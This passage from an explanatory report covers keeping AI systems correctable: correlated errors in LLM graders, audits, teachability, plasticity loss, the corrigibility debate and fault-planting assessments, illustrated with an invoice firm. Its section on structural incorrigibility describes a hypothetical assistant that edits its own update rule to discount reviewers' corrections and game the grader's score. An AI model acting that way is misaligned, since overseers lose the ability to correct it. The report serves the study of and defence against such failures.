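| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face leaderboard | The same | 42% | 13% |
| Rao and Callison-Burch, Jev | Language models repeat its most confident errors | 96.0% | 50.3% |
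| Rao and Callison-Burch, Decider | The same | 86.5% | 47.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Three leading judges err together | 7.7 times the expected rate | 1 |

None of these figures is an ordinary error overlap. Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong. If a grader is wrong on half the questions a component gets wrong, and gives the same answer as the component on 60 per cent of those, the overlap is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Rao and Callison-Burch chose the errors on which disagreement was probably least likely. They also used human ratings as the reference, often on graded scales, so some shared "errors" may reflect conventions that the raters followed but the models weren't told about. Still, all three studies found much more agreement on errors than chance would produce.

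Better models don't solve this. The three leading judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on one dataset, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. To express what that costs, Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula for the effective number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Three judges with ρ = 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. In a larger panel, which used five open models with two prompts each, ρ was only 0.21, but ten judges were still worth only about 3.5.

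Choosing graders from different companies may help less than hoped. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared somewhat more errors, but that accurate models shared many errors even across companies. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). Adding weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones roughly doubled its effective size, from 1.88 to 3.83. But accuracy matters as well as independence, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading judges alone.

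Shared errors also distort comparisons between models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model 67 per cent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. If the invoice firm used that judge to choose its next decision model, it would probably choose the worse one.

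On some tasks, model graders can still be about as accurate as people. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested how well 18 models judge whether long research reports and coding sessions meet specific requirements. The best model scored 94.7 on research and another scored 89.4 on coding, on a scale where random guessing scores 50. Human annotators scored 94.5 and 90.5. These accuracy scores don't show how many errors the graders had in common.

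The requirements in that test were clear and had yes-or-no answers, because Peng and colleagues had removed any that were subjective or impossible to verify. Model graders probably do best on such questions. "Does the invoice quantity match the delivery note?" is a safer question for the firm's grader than "Was this a good decision?"

Overlap can also change even if the grader stays the same. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that weak models make more surface errors, such as self-contradictions, which verifiers catch easily. A better model makes fewer of these, so its remaining errors are harder to catch. A firm that measured its grader against last year's decision model should measure it again before using it on this year's.

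### A grader that repeats 12 of 20 errors

Suppose the decision model gets 20 of 1,000 invoices wrong, and the grader passes 12 of those 20 as correct. The grader's error overlap is 12/20 = 0.6, so it can catch at most 8 of the errors. A faster feedback path or a more diligent engineer can't raise that limit. In general, if a component makes E errors and a grader's overlap is O, the grader can catch at most (1 − O)E of them.

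Now suppose that everything else works. All 8 errors reach the right engineer, and retraining removes them without adding new ones. The model now makes 12 errors per 1,000 invoices, and the grader passes every one. Its overlap has risen from 0.6 to 1 because the firm fixed the errors the grader caught. The weekly report shows no errors, although the true rate is 1.2 per cent. If nobody else checks the decisions, the firm may well conclude that it no longer needs its reviewers.

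Running the grader again won't find the remaining errors if it gives the same verdicts. A second grader that missed 60 per cent of errors independently of the first would catch about 5 of the 12. If it shared most of the first grader's blind spots, it might catch only one. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the extreme case with ten safety measures that each fail 10 per cent of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10 per cent if the measures always fail together.

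### Auditing graders and reviewers

To find the 12 errors, the firm has to examine decisions on which the model and the grader agree. Many offices send reviewers only the disagreements, so the reviewers never see an error that both made.

Suppose the grader flags 40 decisions in each 1,000, consisting of the 8 errors it catches and 32 false alarms. The other 960 decisions contain the 12 errors it misses. The firm has time for 100 reviews, so it reviews all 40 flagged decisions and a random 60 of the rest. That sample will contain fewer than one missed error on average, but the results add up. After 10,000 decisions, reviewers will have confirmed 80 caught errors and examined 600 of the 9,600 unflagged decisions. If they find 8 errors among the 600, the firm can estimate that the grader missed 8 × 16 = 128 in all. The estimated error overlap is

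128 / (128 + 80) ≈ 0.62

which is close to the true 0.6. With only 8 missed errors in the sample, the margin is wide, and the true figure could easily be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.75. That is still enough to show that a report of no errors would be false.

The audit works only if the reviewers have better information than the grader. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. Kim and colleagues advise calibrating each combination of judge and model against ground truth, since a judge that works well for one model may not work well for another. For the invoice firm, trusted examples are decisions that somebody has checked against the signed contracts rather than the index.

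Peng and colleagues' test shows what it takes to produce good examples. They first tried out several annotation teams and chose the most accurate. Two groups then labelled every case independently and agreed on 90.4 per cent of them. Since two groups labelling at random would agree on about half, a common measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, comes to

(0.904 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.808

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They settled the disagreements by going back to the evidence. The 2,458 labels took about 500 hours of skilled work, or roughly 12 minutes each. As in the invoice firm, this procedure can't correct a mistake that both groups made, so it would be worth rechecking some of the cases on which they agreed.

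The question an auditor asks also matters. Jin and colleagues improved their graders by replacing "Is this answer correct?" with a narrower test. The model first identifies a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival one. A fresh copy, which sees neither answer, then examines the image for that detail, and what it finds decides the verdict. In an early trial, this caught 23.9 per cent of the wrong answers that the graders had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1 per cent of the right ones. The invoice firm can do the same with people. It can ask a clerk to find the 3 August price of a box in the signed contract, without telling her what the assistant paid, instead of asking her whether an approval of £1,200 looks right.

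If an audit finds a weakness in the grader, changing the grader's instructions may be enough to fix it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models and people could find flaws in written reasoning. Both had the most trouble with omissions, where a necessary step was missing. A model detected 31 per cent of omissions with a general prompt and 79 per cent with a prompt that listed the types of error to look for, while its false alarm rate on sound reasoning stayed at 20 per cent. A prompt that asked specifically about omissions raised detection to 90 per cent, but it also raised the false alarm rate to 50 per cent.

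A similar list would probably help the firm's reviewers. A missing credit note is easy to overlook because nothing on the screen looks wrong. The team leader could add "Is there a credit note?" to the labelling instructions and compare the reviewers' verdicts with the trusted examples before and after the change. She should keep those examples out of the training material so that they remain a held-out check.

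## Keeping a system correctable as it learns and changes

An audit describes the invoice system on the day of the audit. Later updates change what the system does and can also change how well it responds to further updates. Suppose the firm retrains its decision model in January on 200 corrected invoices, and errors on double delivery charges fall from 50 in 1,000 to 5. In December it uses another 200 corrections to fix an equally common mistake with credit notes, and errors fall only from 50 in 1,000 to 30. Credit notes may be harder to learn, or the model may have become harder to teach. The firm can't tell which, because it corrected a different mistake each time. Overall accuracy is 98 per cent in both months, so the weekly report gives no warning.

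The formal requirement is that a permitted setting with a lower error exists. In December such settings probably still exist, but the retraining job may no longer reach one with the corrections and time the firm has. A component that passed in January can therefore fail in December, even if nobody removed its check, its update or its feedback path.

Some of the causes lie outside the model. For example, the decision model had adapted to prices with tax, so a small repair to the extractor became a large one. Each such adaptation adds work to the next correction.

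### Teachability

In their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Wang and colleagues call a self-modifying agent teachable if, after any sequence of changes it is allowed to make to itself, it can still absorb new information from people and use it in its decisions. This information might be a correction, a revised constraint or a different goal. A change is allowed if the agent's own approval layer or an outside gate lets it through. The definition applies to a stated range of conditions.

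They describe the learner at time t by five parts:

ℓ(t) = (H, A, M, S, R)

| Part | What it determines | Counterpart in the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| H, the hypothesis space | What the learner can represent | The details of an invoice that the decision model can take into account |
| A, the update algorithm | How far new evidence changes the learner | The retraining job, including the weight it gives to reviewers' verdicts |
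| M, the meta-decision layer | Which changes to itself the learner accepts | The release test |
| S, the internal state | Which memories and logs persist | The file of past approvals |
| R, the reward interface | What counts as success | The grader's score |

Wang and colleagues say that most safety work concerns R (through training on human preferences) and S (through monitoring and sandboxes). An agent that controls the other three parts can make that work ineffective. This could happen, for example, if the firm lets the assistant edit its own machinery to raise the grader's score.

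Correction can fail when a system no longer represents the information that the correction depends on. For example, an assistant that processes invoices might stop storing their dates, because they take up space and rarely affect its score. Reviewers later try to teach it that the right price depends on which contract was in force on the invoice date. Without the dates, it can't represent that rule, so it memorises the corrected invoices and gets the next one wrong.

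The update rule is another point of failure. Suppose each round of training changes the model by

a × (push from the grader's score) + b × (push from reviewers' corrections)

The reviewers' corrections sometimes lower the grader's score because the grader misses errors that the reviewers catch. The assistant therefore cuts b from 1 to 0.01. All else being equal, a correction now needs about 100 times as many examples to have the same effect.

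An engineer notices this and sets b back to 1. But the release test rejects any version that scores lower with the grader, so it blocks the repaired version. This failure of approval is the reason for a protected gate that only people can edit.

In all three cases, the retraining job runs every week and logs the corrections as processed. Wang and colleagues call the outcome structural incorrigibility. The agent described by Soares and colleagues had a reason to prevent its programmers from changing its goal, but this system can become uncorrectable just by making edits that raise its score.

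They add a statistical argument that a learner whose capacity grows much faster than the number of corrections can fit each correction as a special case without changing its general behaviour. For example, a model that receives 50 corrections about one supplier's delivery charges might learn only to refer that supplier's invoices. This does happen, but capacity alone predicts it poorly. Large neural networks often generalise from far fewer examples than they have parameters, as the automated repair of Claude Opus 4.8 showed.

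### The experiment on correction after further training

Wang and colleagues illustrate the update failure with a small artificial classification task. One learner stops training at a fixed budget, while the other trains for 2.4 times as long. Both then receive the same limited correction, and the experimenters measure how much each improves on unseen correction cases. The generalisation gap in the table is the loss on test data minus the loss on training data.

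| Measure | Stopped at the budget | Kept training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | 0.917 ± 0.004 | 0.915 ± 0.005 |
| Accuracy on shifted data | 0.369 ± 0.058 | 0.370 ± 0.053 |
| Generalisation gap | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Accuracy after the correction | 0.629 ± 0.044 | 0.620 ± 0.041 |
| Gain from the correction | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |
| Gain per unit of change in the weights | 0.080 ± 0.052 | 0.061 ± 0.039 |

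Accuracy hardly differs between the two learners, but the generalisation gap nearly doubles. The gain from the correction is 11.8 per cent smaller in total and 23.4 per cent smaller per unit of weight change. A third learner, which had only just exceeded the budget, falls between the other two on all the correction measures.

These percentages make the result look stronger than it is. The correction raised accuracy by 0.50 percentage points in one learner and 0.44 in the other, or 50 and 44 more correct answers on 10,000 cases. The difference of 0.06 points is less than a fifth of the spread in either figure, so it could easily be due to chance. Neither learner edited its own machinery, since one simply trained for longer. Wang and colleagues call the study a toy and don't offer it as validation for large systems. It shows what a loss of teachability would look like and how to measure it,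 but doesn't establish that the loss occurs.

### Loss of plasticity

Better evidence comes from research on loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time learns less from any further training. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, where new learning erases old and the model must be retrained on what it lost.

Researchers reported the effect more than two decades ago, and Dohare and colleagues brought it wide attention with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. In experiments based on images of handwritten digits, they found that it tends to appear after long training on changing data, and sooner in smaller networks. It remained unclear whether the effect matters for language models, because most experiments used small networks, images or artificial text.

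Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested it on natural language. They trained eight models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters outside the word-embedding table, on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn. Each language lasted for 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and then the cycle began again. At the end of each cycle they did the following:

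1. Copy the model.
2. Train the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which the original never sees.
3. Measure its error on other Vietnamese text throughout this training, and take the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area means that the copy learned faster.
4. Discard the copy and continue training the original.

They report the change since the first cycle as

100 × (AUC(k) / AUC(1) − 1)

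where AUC(k) is the area after cycle k. At first, most of the larger models learned Vietnamese faster with each cycle, presumably because other languages helped. The area for the largest model fell by more than 1.5 per cent. But all eight models eventually began to get worse. The two smallest did so straight after the first cycle, and the model with 83 million parameters only after the seventh.

The number of language blocks before the decline began fitted a power law:

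T = 1.3 × 10^−5 × P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of 2^0.8269, or about 1.77. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For 7 billion parameters, the figure is about 9 trillion. This is consistent with a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues, who found that billion-parameter models did worse after fine-tuning if their original training had gone beyond 2 trillion tokens. They found no consistent effect in 7-billion-parameter models trained on that amount.

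The three smallest models also declined when Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained them on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of language weren't necessary for the decline. The 27-million-parameter model fell back to its original learning speed after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated.

They conclude that loss of plasticity is a fundamental and extremely general property of neural network training. That claim is too strong for the evidence. Their largest model had 314 million parameters, and they tested the constant mixture only on models of up to 27 million. The effect was also small enough for differences between languages to obscure it, and learning a whole language is unlike learning that credit notes matter. Still, the study makes it unsafe to assume that a model will remain as teachable as it was at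 release, or that a larger one will solve the problem.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' results give a reason to measure a model's ability to learn directly, because none of the internal signs they tracked was reliable. They tracked the average size of the weights, the share of units with almost no activity, and the share of attention heads (the parts that select which earlier words to use) that attended to nearly everything or nearly nothing. In the 53-million-parameter model, the weights grew over the first seven cycles while learning improved, but in the 106-million-parameter model they shrank from the eighth cycle to the twentieth while learning got worse. More than 95 per cent of the units in one layer of the 53-million model became almost inactive, yet the 12-million model, which lost the most ability to learn, showed no rise in inactive units after the fifth cycle.

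### Would a nearly correctable system repair itself?

These results concern systems that take no part in their own repair. Some researchers hope that a capable AI system would help, so that it only needs to be close to corrigible at the start. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a corrigible agent prefers to build agents that share its overseer's preferences, even if it slightly misunderstands those preferences. For example, an assistant might slightly overestimate how much the accounts manager values speed. It still knows that she would want this error corrected, so it helps her correct it in the next version. A range of imperfect starting points would then lead to the same good result. Christiano compared this range to a basin of attraction, where a ball released from any point rolls down to the same low point.

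*0. CAST*, by Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes making corrigibility an AI system's only goal. Harms argues that corrigibility is almost unique among useful goals because an agent with this goal does not try to protect it from change. An agent that wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep that goal, but a nearly corrigible agent would tend to help people who want to make it more corrigible.

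Jeremy Gillen, who used to work at the same institute, disputes this in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He accepts that engineers can find, understand and fix faults, but expects this process to "run out of fuel" once they have fixed everything their tests can detect. He compares it to building a new kind of cargo ship that its builders can test only on a lake. Leaks and drag are easy to find there, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and repairing every fault that appears on the lake will not make it strong enough. The builders also need a theory of how the ocean's waves and salt water differ from conditions on the lake.

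In the laboratory, an AI system has little power, has learned little since training and has not thought about improving itself. Some faults could stay hidden until it has helped with ten large research projects and redesigned parts of itself. Gillen illustrates such faults with human examples. A person may have an ambition they never consider because it seems out of reach, or a habit that pleases their teachers until they examine it closely. The AI system can't report such a fault if it doesn't know about it. When a fault does appear in testing, developers can train the behaviour away without learning whether they removed the cause or only the evidence.

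The invoice firm ran out of fuel in this way once it had fixed every error that its grader could catch.

One reader of Gillen's post asked why there couldn't be a middle stage, in which a system has started to encounter its hidden faults and reports them while it still wants to. Gillen agreed this could happen but thought most of his examples were all or nothing, since people who notice that they don't endorse a habit usually notice it at once. The reader replied that habits take a long time to change, and that people who lose their religious faith often do so in stages. Gillen accepted the comparison and likened developers to a pastor who tries to catch the doubts in time. He still expected the change to be hard to catch, because it can be fast or messy.

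Another reader asked whether the argument assumes that the system has no underlying corrigible motive. Gillen answered that this is closer to a conclusion, because the tests don't distinguish the intended design from the many others that would also pass them.

Engineers can also recreate some of the conditions of real use during testing. Shipbuilders can leave bolts in warm seawater until they have rusted as much as they would in ten years, then measure how much load they bear. Similarly, developers can put a copy of a system through a year's worth of updates before the original receives them. Gillen objects to such proposals because a system cleverer than its testers may recognise the test and behave well during it. This is a serious problem for such a system, but much less of one for an invoice assistant.

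Harms has since conceded that the basin metaphor hides the fact that two systems can behave almost identically but be built very differently. If no neural network could be perfectly corrigible, a nearly corrigible one might need an entirely new architecture to improve further, and such a large change could produce something much worse. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* objects that Christiano's argument also needs a basin around human values, because an agent that helps its overseers improve it will improve only by their standards.

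Neither side has much evidence. Robert Wiblin's interview with Harms, recorded in October 2025, came with a note that essentially no empirical work had tested his proposal. Gillen considers the iterative path "near guaranteed to fail", but he based this on imagining possible hidden faults and judging by feel how many there were. He admits this method could mislead him in either direction. According to *AI Corrigibility Debate*, the two men agree that superintelligent AI is an imminent threat to human survival. They disagree about whether aiming for corrigibility would lead to better behaviour on an early attempt.

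The safest conclusion is that a system's willingness to be corrected makes it easier to repair faults that people can detect, but doesn't provide a way to detect the others.

### Whether correction can keep pace at all

A more pessimistic argument is that no correction process could contain the effects of a sufficiently independent AI system, meaning machinery that learns and also maintains and reproduces its own parts without people. To control its effects on the world, such machinery would have to detect them, model them, simulate what happens next, compare the result with some standard and correct the difference. Every step is incomplete, and the errors build up. Some uncorrected effects would help the machinery's parts survive and multiply, and so would become more common. Since chips and factories need different conditions from human bodies, the machinery would, on this argument, eventually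 make the Earth uninhabitable for people.

Control is always incomplete, but it can still be sufficient. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking the air molecules. In Friedland's four-part system, the parts that nobody could observe did no harm because they decayed on their own. A controller needs to handle the disturbances that would otherwise grow.

Another premise, that monitoring a piece of code always takes more code than the piece contains, is false for formal verification, where a small program can check a proof that a huge one found. The premise is more plausible for open-ended effects on the world, where nobody can write down what to check.

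Delay is the most convincing part of the argument, and control theory can make it exact for a simple case. Suppose an error x grows at rate a by itself, and a controller pushes back in proportion to a reading that is τ days old:

dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

Some value of k will make the error die away if and only if the growth rate a multiplied by the delay τ is less than 1. An error that doubles every week has a = ln 2 / 7 ≈ 0.099 per day, so this kind of correction works only if the delay is less than about ten days. Better prediction can raise that limit, and faster growth lowers it. Whether correction keeps pace therefore depends on how fast the error grows, how long the delay is and how good the prediction is. Anyone arguing that correction must always fail would have to show that harmful effects will grow faster than people can respond.

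The selection premise requires parts that vary, copy themselves and survive without human help. Current AI systems depend on people for their chips, power and repairs, and people decide which versions to copy. Selection still happens, because people who discard every version with a visible fault will be left with the versions whose faults are hidden. This is close to Gillen's point and is a good reason to improve the checks, but it doesn't show that the faults must be lethal.

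The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from different needs to certain extinction. It assumes that nothing could keep the two sets of needs in balance for long, which is what the argument is meant to prove. The usual reply, that a well-aligned system would notice the danger and avoid it, also assumes its conclusion. Neither side has a formal proof, so the claim remains a conjecture about machinery that doesn't exist yet.

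Suppose the invoice firm's assistant goes from processing 1,000 invoices a day to 20,000, while reviewers still examine 100 decisions a week. Their sample measures the error rate as precisely as before, but each day that an error goes uncorrected now causes 20 times as many wrong payments. The deadline for correcting errors should therefore get shorter as the system does more.

### Practical measures and their costs

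The firm can check whether its model is becoming harder to train by repeating the same training exercise after every major change. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' Vietnamese test is a good template, and Wang and colleagues recommend similar tests with a fixed batch of corrections. The exercise should use something the model can't learn any other way, such as an invented rule that invoices with a reference number beginning with K need a second signature. An engineer copies the model, trains the copy on 200 examples for a fixed time, tests it on 500 invoices it hasn't seen, and then deletes the copy.

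| Date | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| January | 50% | 90% |
| June | 50% | 88% |
| December | 50% | 71% |

With 500 test cases, the standard error of each later score is roughly 1 to 2 percentage points, so chance could explain the drop in June but not the one in December. The firm should also test for damage to other cases, as in the acceptance test for a single update, because a copy could score well on the rule by referring every invoice.

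The exercise's results can depend on what the model learned just before it. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that models learned Vietnamese better straight after English and worse straight after Japanese, so they compared only results that followed languages with similar effects. The invoice firm should likewise avoid comparing a test done after a week of ordinary invoices with one done after a week of unusual ones. Using several invented rules would also help, in case one resembles something in the training data.

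The exercise doesn't affect the working model's performance, because the copy is discarded, but it does take computing time. In the language study, the tests used 5 billion tokens for every 40 billion of training, an extra 12.5 per cent. A firm that tests only after major changes would use less.

Wang and colleagues suggest reserving part of a model for future corrections. Ordinary training wouldn't be allowed to change this part, which might be an adapter (a small set of extra weights that engineers can train while the rest stay fixed). They compare the reserve to the braking distance a driver leaves, and accept that it could reduce performance, but they don't measure the loss or test the idea.

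Other methods try to preserve the ability to learn throughout the network. Dohare and colleagues' continual backpropagation periodically resets inactive units. Weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small during training, has better evidence for language models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports on nine versions of a billion-parameter model, with three strengths of weight decay and three learning rates. After fine-tuning on six sets of reasoning problems, the versions with stronger weight decay did better at every learning rate.

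The drawback, as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note, is a higher loss in the original training. The model that looks best before fine-tuning is not always the best afterwards. A firm that picks a model by its scores at purchase may therefore pick one that is harder to correct.

**Limits on self-modification.** Wang and colleagues propose letting an agent adopt a change only if it preserves both performance and teachability. The correction exercise can test teachability. The firm should compare each new version's score with the original score, not just with the previous version's. If each change is allowed to reduce the gain from the exercise by 5 per cent, ten changes could leave only about 60 per cent of the original gain (0.95^10), even though each one passed.

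The rule can forbid improvements, and nobody seems to have measured how much is lost in a realistic system. In the toy experiment, the learner that kept training past the budget was no more accurate than the one that stopped. But that task left little room for improvement, so the result is unlikely to be typical.

**Restorable earlier versions.** If the December model has become hard to teach, the firm can return to the June model and give it the corrections it has missed. To do this, the firm needs to have saved all the parts that have to match each other, including the weights, the prompt, the contract index, the training data and the retraining code, in storage that the assistant can't overwrite. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so a year of weekly copies needs about 730 gigabytes, which is cheap to store.

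The bigger drawback is that the firm loses what the model has learned since June. It has to repeat six months of retraining, and until that finishes, the assistant will make mistakes that staff thought they had fixed. An engineer can shorten that period by preparing the June model while the December one is still working. She should first run the correction exercise on the restored copy, because it may have the same problem. If it does, the firm will have to go back to an even earlier version or train a new model from the accumulated data.

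## Testing whether the requirement is met

The invoice firm has now filled the two empty cells in its component table. A clerk has compiled a record of which contract was in force on which date, and the engineer who maintains the grader receives the reviewers' spreadsheet every month. The table lists a check, an update and a path between them for every component. But the firm has never used most of these paths to correct a real error, so nobody knows whether they work. An assessor can find out by causing errors on purpose and watching what the firm does.

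### Planting faults and following them

An assessment could go as follows:

1. Trace 20 recent decisions back through every program, file and person that affected them, read the past year's record of changes, and add any component that the firm's list leaves out.
2. Write down what will count as a success, including the deadline for each repair.
3. Plant several faults in each component and keep a sealed register of them.
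4. Mix in sound cases, to see how often the firm "repairs" something that was right.
5. For each fault, record whether and when the firm detected it, attributed it to the right component, delivered the report to somebody who can change that component, and repaired it.
6. Do the same with the evaluators and the update process.
7. Remove any faults that are left, along with anything the system has learned from them.

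The assessor can easily damage most components on purpose, for example by putting an old contract back in the index, lowering the referral threshold from 0.9 to 0.7, or restoring the sentence in the prompt that tolerates price differences of 2 per cent. The decision model is harder to damage. A small program that overrides some of its decisions would test whether reviewers notice the errors, but retraining can't remove a fault that isn't in the weights. To test the repair as well, the assessor has to fine-tune a copy of the model on bad examples and deploy it.

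To test the evaluators, she might delete a line from the grader's instructions or ask one reviewer to record some wrong verdicts. She could also plant faults in pairs, for example by teaching the decision model to approve double delivery charges and removing the grader's instruction to look for them. If nobody notices, the firm has been relying on the grader alone to catch that error.

Some planted faults never affect the system's output. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses the standard engineering terms, in which a fault is a cause and a failure is the wrong behaviour that may follow from it. For example, an outdated contract causes no failure if its supplier sends no invoices that month. The assessor should therefore confirm that a fault changed at least one output before counting it as missed.

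The second and fourth steps follow Reynolds, who wants the target and the criterion for improvement declared before anyone sees the results. He also distinguishes how often a correction route is used from how well it works. A route gets little use when its component is nearly flawless, and even a mediocre checker can be busy when the component is poor. The number of tickets the firm closed last year is therefore little evidence of the quality of the component or the route. It is better to measure how often errors are appropriately repaired, together with how often the firm interferes with correct outputs.

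One manager outside the checking staff should hold a copy of the register, so she can stop any payment that a planted fault would send to the wrong account.

### Forty-eight repairs out of 100

Suppose the assessor plants 100 faults, all of which change some output. (All figures for the firm are illustrative.) She has decided in advance that the firm should repair at least 80 per cent of the faults in each component within the deadline. A component passes if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for its repair rate is above 80 per cent, and fails if the whole interval is below 80 per cent. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

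| Component | Planted | Detected | Attributed | Delivered | Repaired | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text extractor | 20 | 17 | 16 | 16 | 15 | Not shown |
| Contract retrieval | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Fail |
| Decision model | 20 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 8 | Fail |
| Prompt | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | Not shown |
| Referral threshold | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Not shown |
| Automated grader | 10 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | Fail |
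| Human reviewers | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | Fail |
| Retraining job | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Not shown |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 57 | 51 | 48 | |

The firm detected 60 faults and repaired 48, so it corrected 48 per cent. The standard error is

√(0.48 × 0.52 / 100) ≈ 0.05

and the 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 38 to 58 per cent.

That total helps track progress, but the formal requirement applies to each component, and the rows show different problems. The clerk compares only one contract in five with her new record each month, so she found two of the ten outdated contracts. Reviewers noticed most of the grader's faults, but the spreadsheet lists only the number of wrong verdicts. For six of the seven faults they found, the engineer never learned which invoices were involved, so the assessor did not count those six as delivered.

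No component passed, partly because it takes far more evidence to show that a component is good than that it is bad. The grader's one repair in ten is enough to fail it, since that result is compatible with a true rate of at most about 45 per cent. But the prompt's eight repairs in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent. To show a rate above 80 per cent, the firm would have to repair at least 17 planted faults without missing any, and to show a rate above 95 per cent, at least 72.

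### Why real faults are harder to find

The interval accounts for chance in the choice of faults, but planted faults are probably also easier to find than real ones, and the interval doesn't account for that. An assessor can plant only the faults she thinks of. Her faults begin abruptly, whereas a real one may grow over months as suppliers change their layouts. Planted faults may also look artificial, as injected errors seem to have done in the tests of automated attribution.

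The detection rate for planted faults can also overstate the rate for real ones, because the real faults still in a system are those its checks have already missed. Suppose 100 real faults enter the system at once, half of them obvious and half subtle. Each month, the checks find 90 per cent of the remaining obvious faults and 10 per cent of the remaining subtle ones. A planted set with the same initial mixture would have a detection rate of 50 per cent in the first month. After two months, about 41 real faults are left, nearly all of them subtle, and the next month's checks will find only about 11 per cent of them.

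How the assessor runs the test can add to the difference. Polat and colleagues tried their chemistry checker both on stored answers and during live correction. It caught 92 per cent of wrong molecular formulas in stored answers and 82 per cent live. For wrong formation energies, it caught 31 per cent in stored answers and 19 per cent live. A live model may phrase its answer so that the program can't find the claim. So the assessor should put faults into the working system rather than give reviewers a folder of bad decisions.

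She can make the test more realistic by undoing old fixes, since those faults really happened, and by asking someone outside the firm to suggest more. She can also compare the result with errors found in other ways. If supplier complaints uncover 20 wrong payments and the firm's checks had caught only 5 of them, its detection rate for real errors may be closer to 25 per cent than to 60. This comparison is also biased, because suppliers rarely complain about being overpaid.

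### When correction does more harm than good

The 48 per cent also leaves out the damage that correction can do. Reviewers may overrule a decision that was right, or a retrained model may start getting some invoices wrong. Polat and colleagues' formula, which earlier helped to explain why finding errors doesn't always reduce them, allows for this damage. In their own notation,

e1 = e0(1 − rd·rp) + (1 − e0)·φ·ρ

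where e0 and e1 are the shares of outputs that are wrong before and after correction. To derive it, consider the wrong outputs and the right ones separately. A wrong output becomes right only if the check flags it, with probability rd, and the repair then succeeds, with probability rp. The wrong outputs that stay wrong therefore make up e0(1 − rd·rp) of the total. A right output becomes wrong only if the check flags it by mistake, with probability φ, and the repair then breaks it, with probability ρ, so these add (1 − e0)·φ·ρ. Outputs that the check doesn't flag stay as they were, and the sum of the two terms is e1.

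Polat and colleagues estimated these rates by putting 528 questions about molecules and crystals to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B, three times each. When a claim disagreed with the database, the program gave the model the database value and asked again. The researchers fixed the questions, the reference answers and the program's settings before grading. Without correction, the models made no mistakes on the formulas of the best-known compounds but got 58 per cent wrong for the most recent ones.

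Correction reduced the share of wrong formulas from 22 to 4 per cent. The model repaired 80 to 97 per cent of the wrong answers that the program detected, depending on the kind of claim. The detection rate varied much more, from 19 to 94 per cent, and largely determined how much each kind of claim improved. The program detected only 19 per cent of wrong formation energies, and their error rate fell from 31 to 24 per cent. Qwen3-235B got 59 per cent of its formation energies wrong, but the program detected none of its 57 errors and the model did not improve. In a separate test, Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its formulas wrong, and correction didn't fix them because the program couldn't read the subscript characters the model used.

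Polat and colleagues conclude that detection is the bottleneck. The invoice firm's results fit this, since 40 of its 52 uncorrected faults were missed at detection. But repair was easy in the chemistry study because the program supplied the right value and only one answer had to change. Teaching a model not to repeat a mistake is much harder. The 4 per cent error rate after correction also covers only answers from which the program could extract a formula. Counting missing formulas as errors raises it to 25 per cent. The equation is true by definition, so the evidence lies in the measured rates.

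The assessor can do the same calculation for the invoice firm. From her planted faults, she can estimate rd = 60/100 = 0.6 and rp = 48/60 = 0.8, assuming each fault spoils about the same number of outputs. She also mixed in 200 sound cases. The firm flagged 10 of them and broke 2 of those 10, so φ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2. The table applies these rates to 10,000 outputs from a poor component and from a good one.

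| | 10% wrong at first | 2% wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before correction | 1,000 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs repaired | 480 | 96 |
| Right outputs broken | 90 | 98 |
| Wrong after correction | 610 | 202 |
| Error rate after correction | 6.1% | 2.02% |

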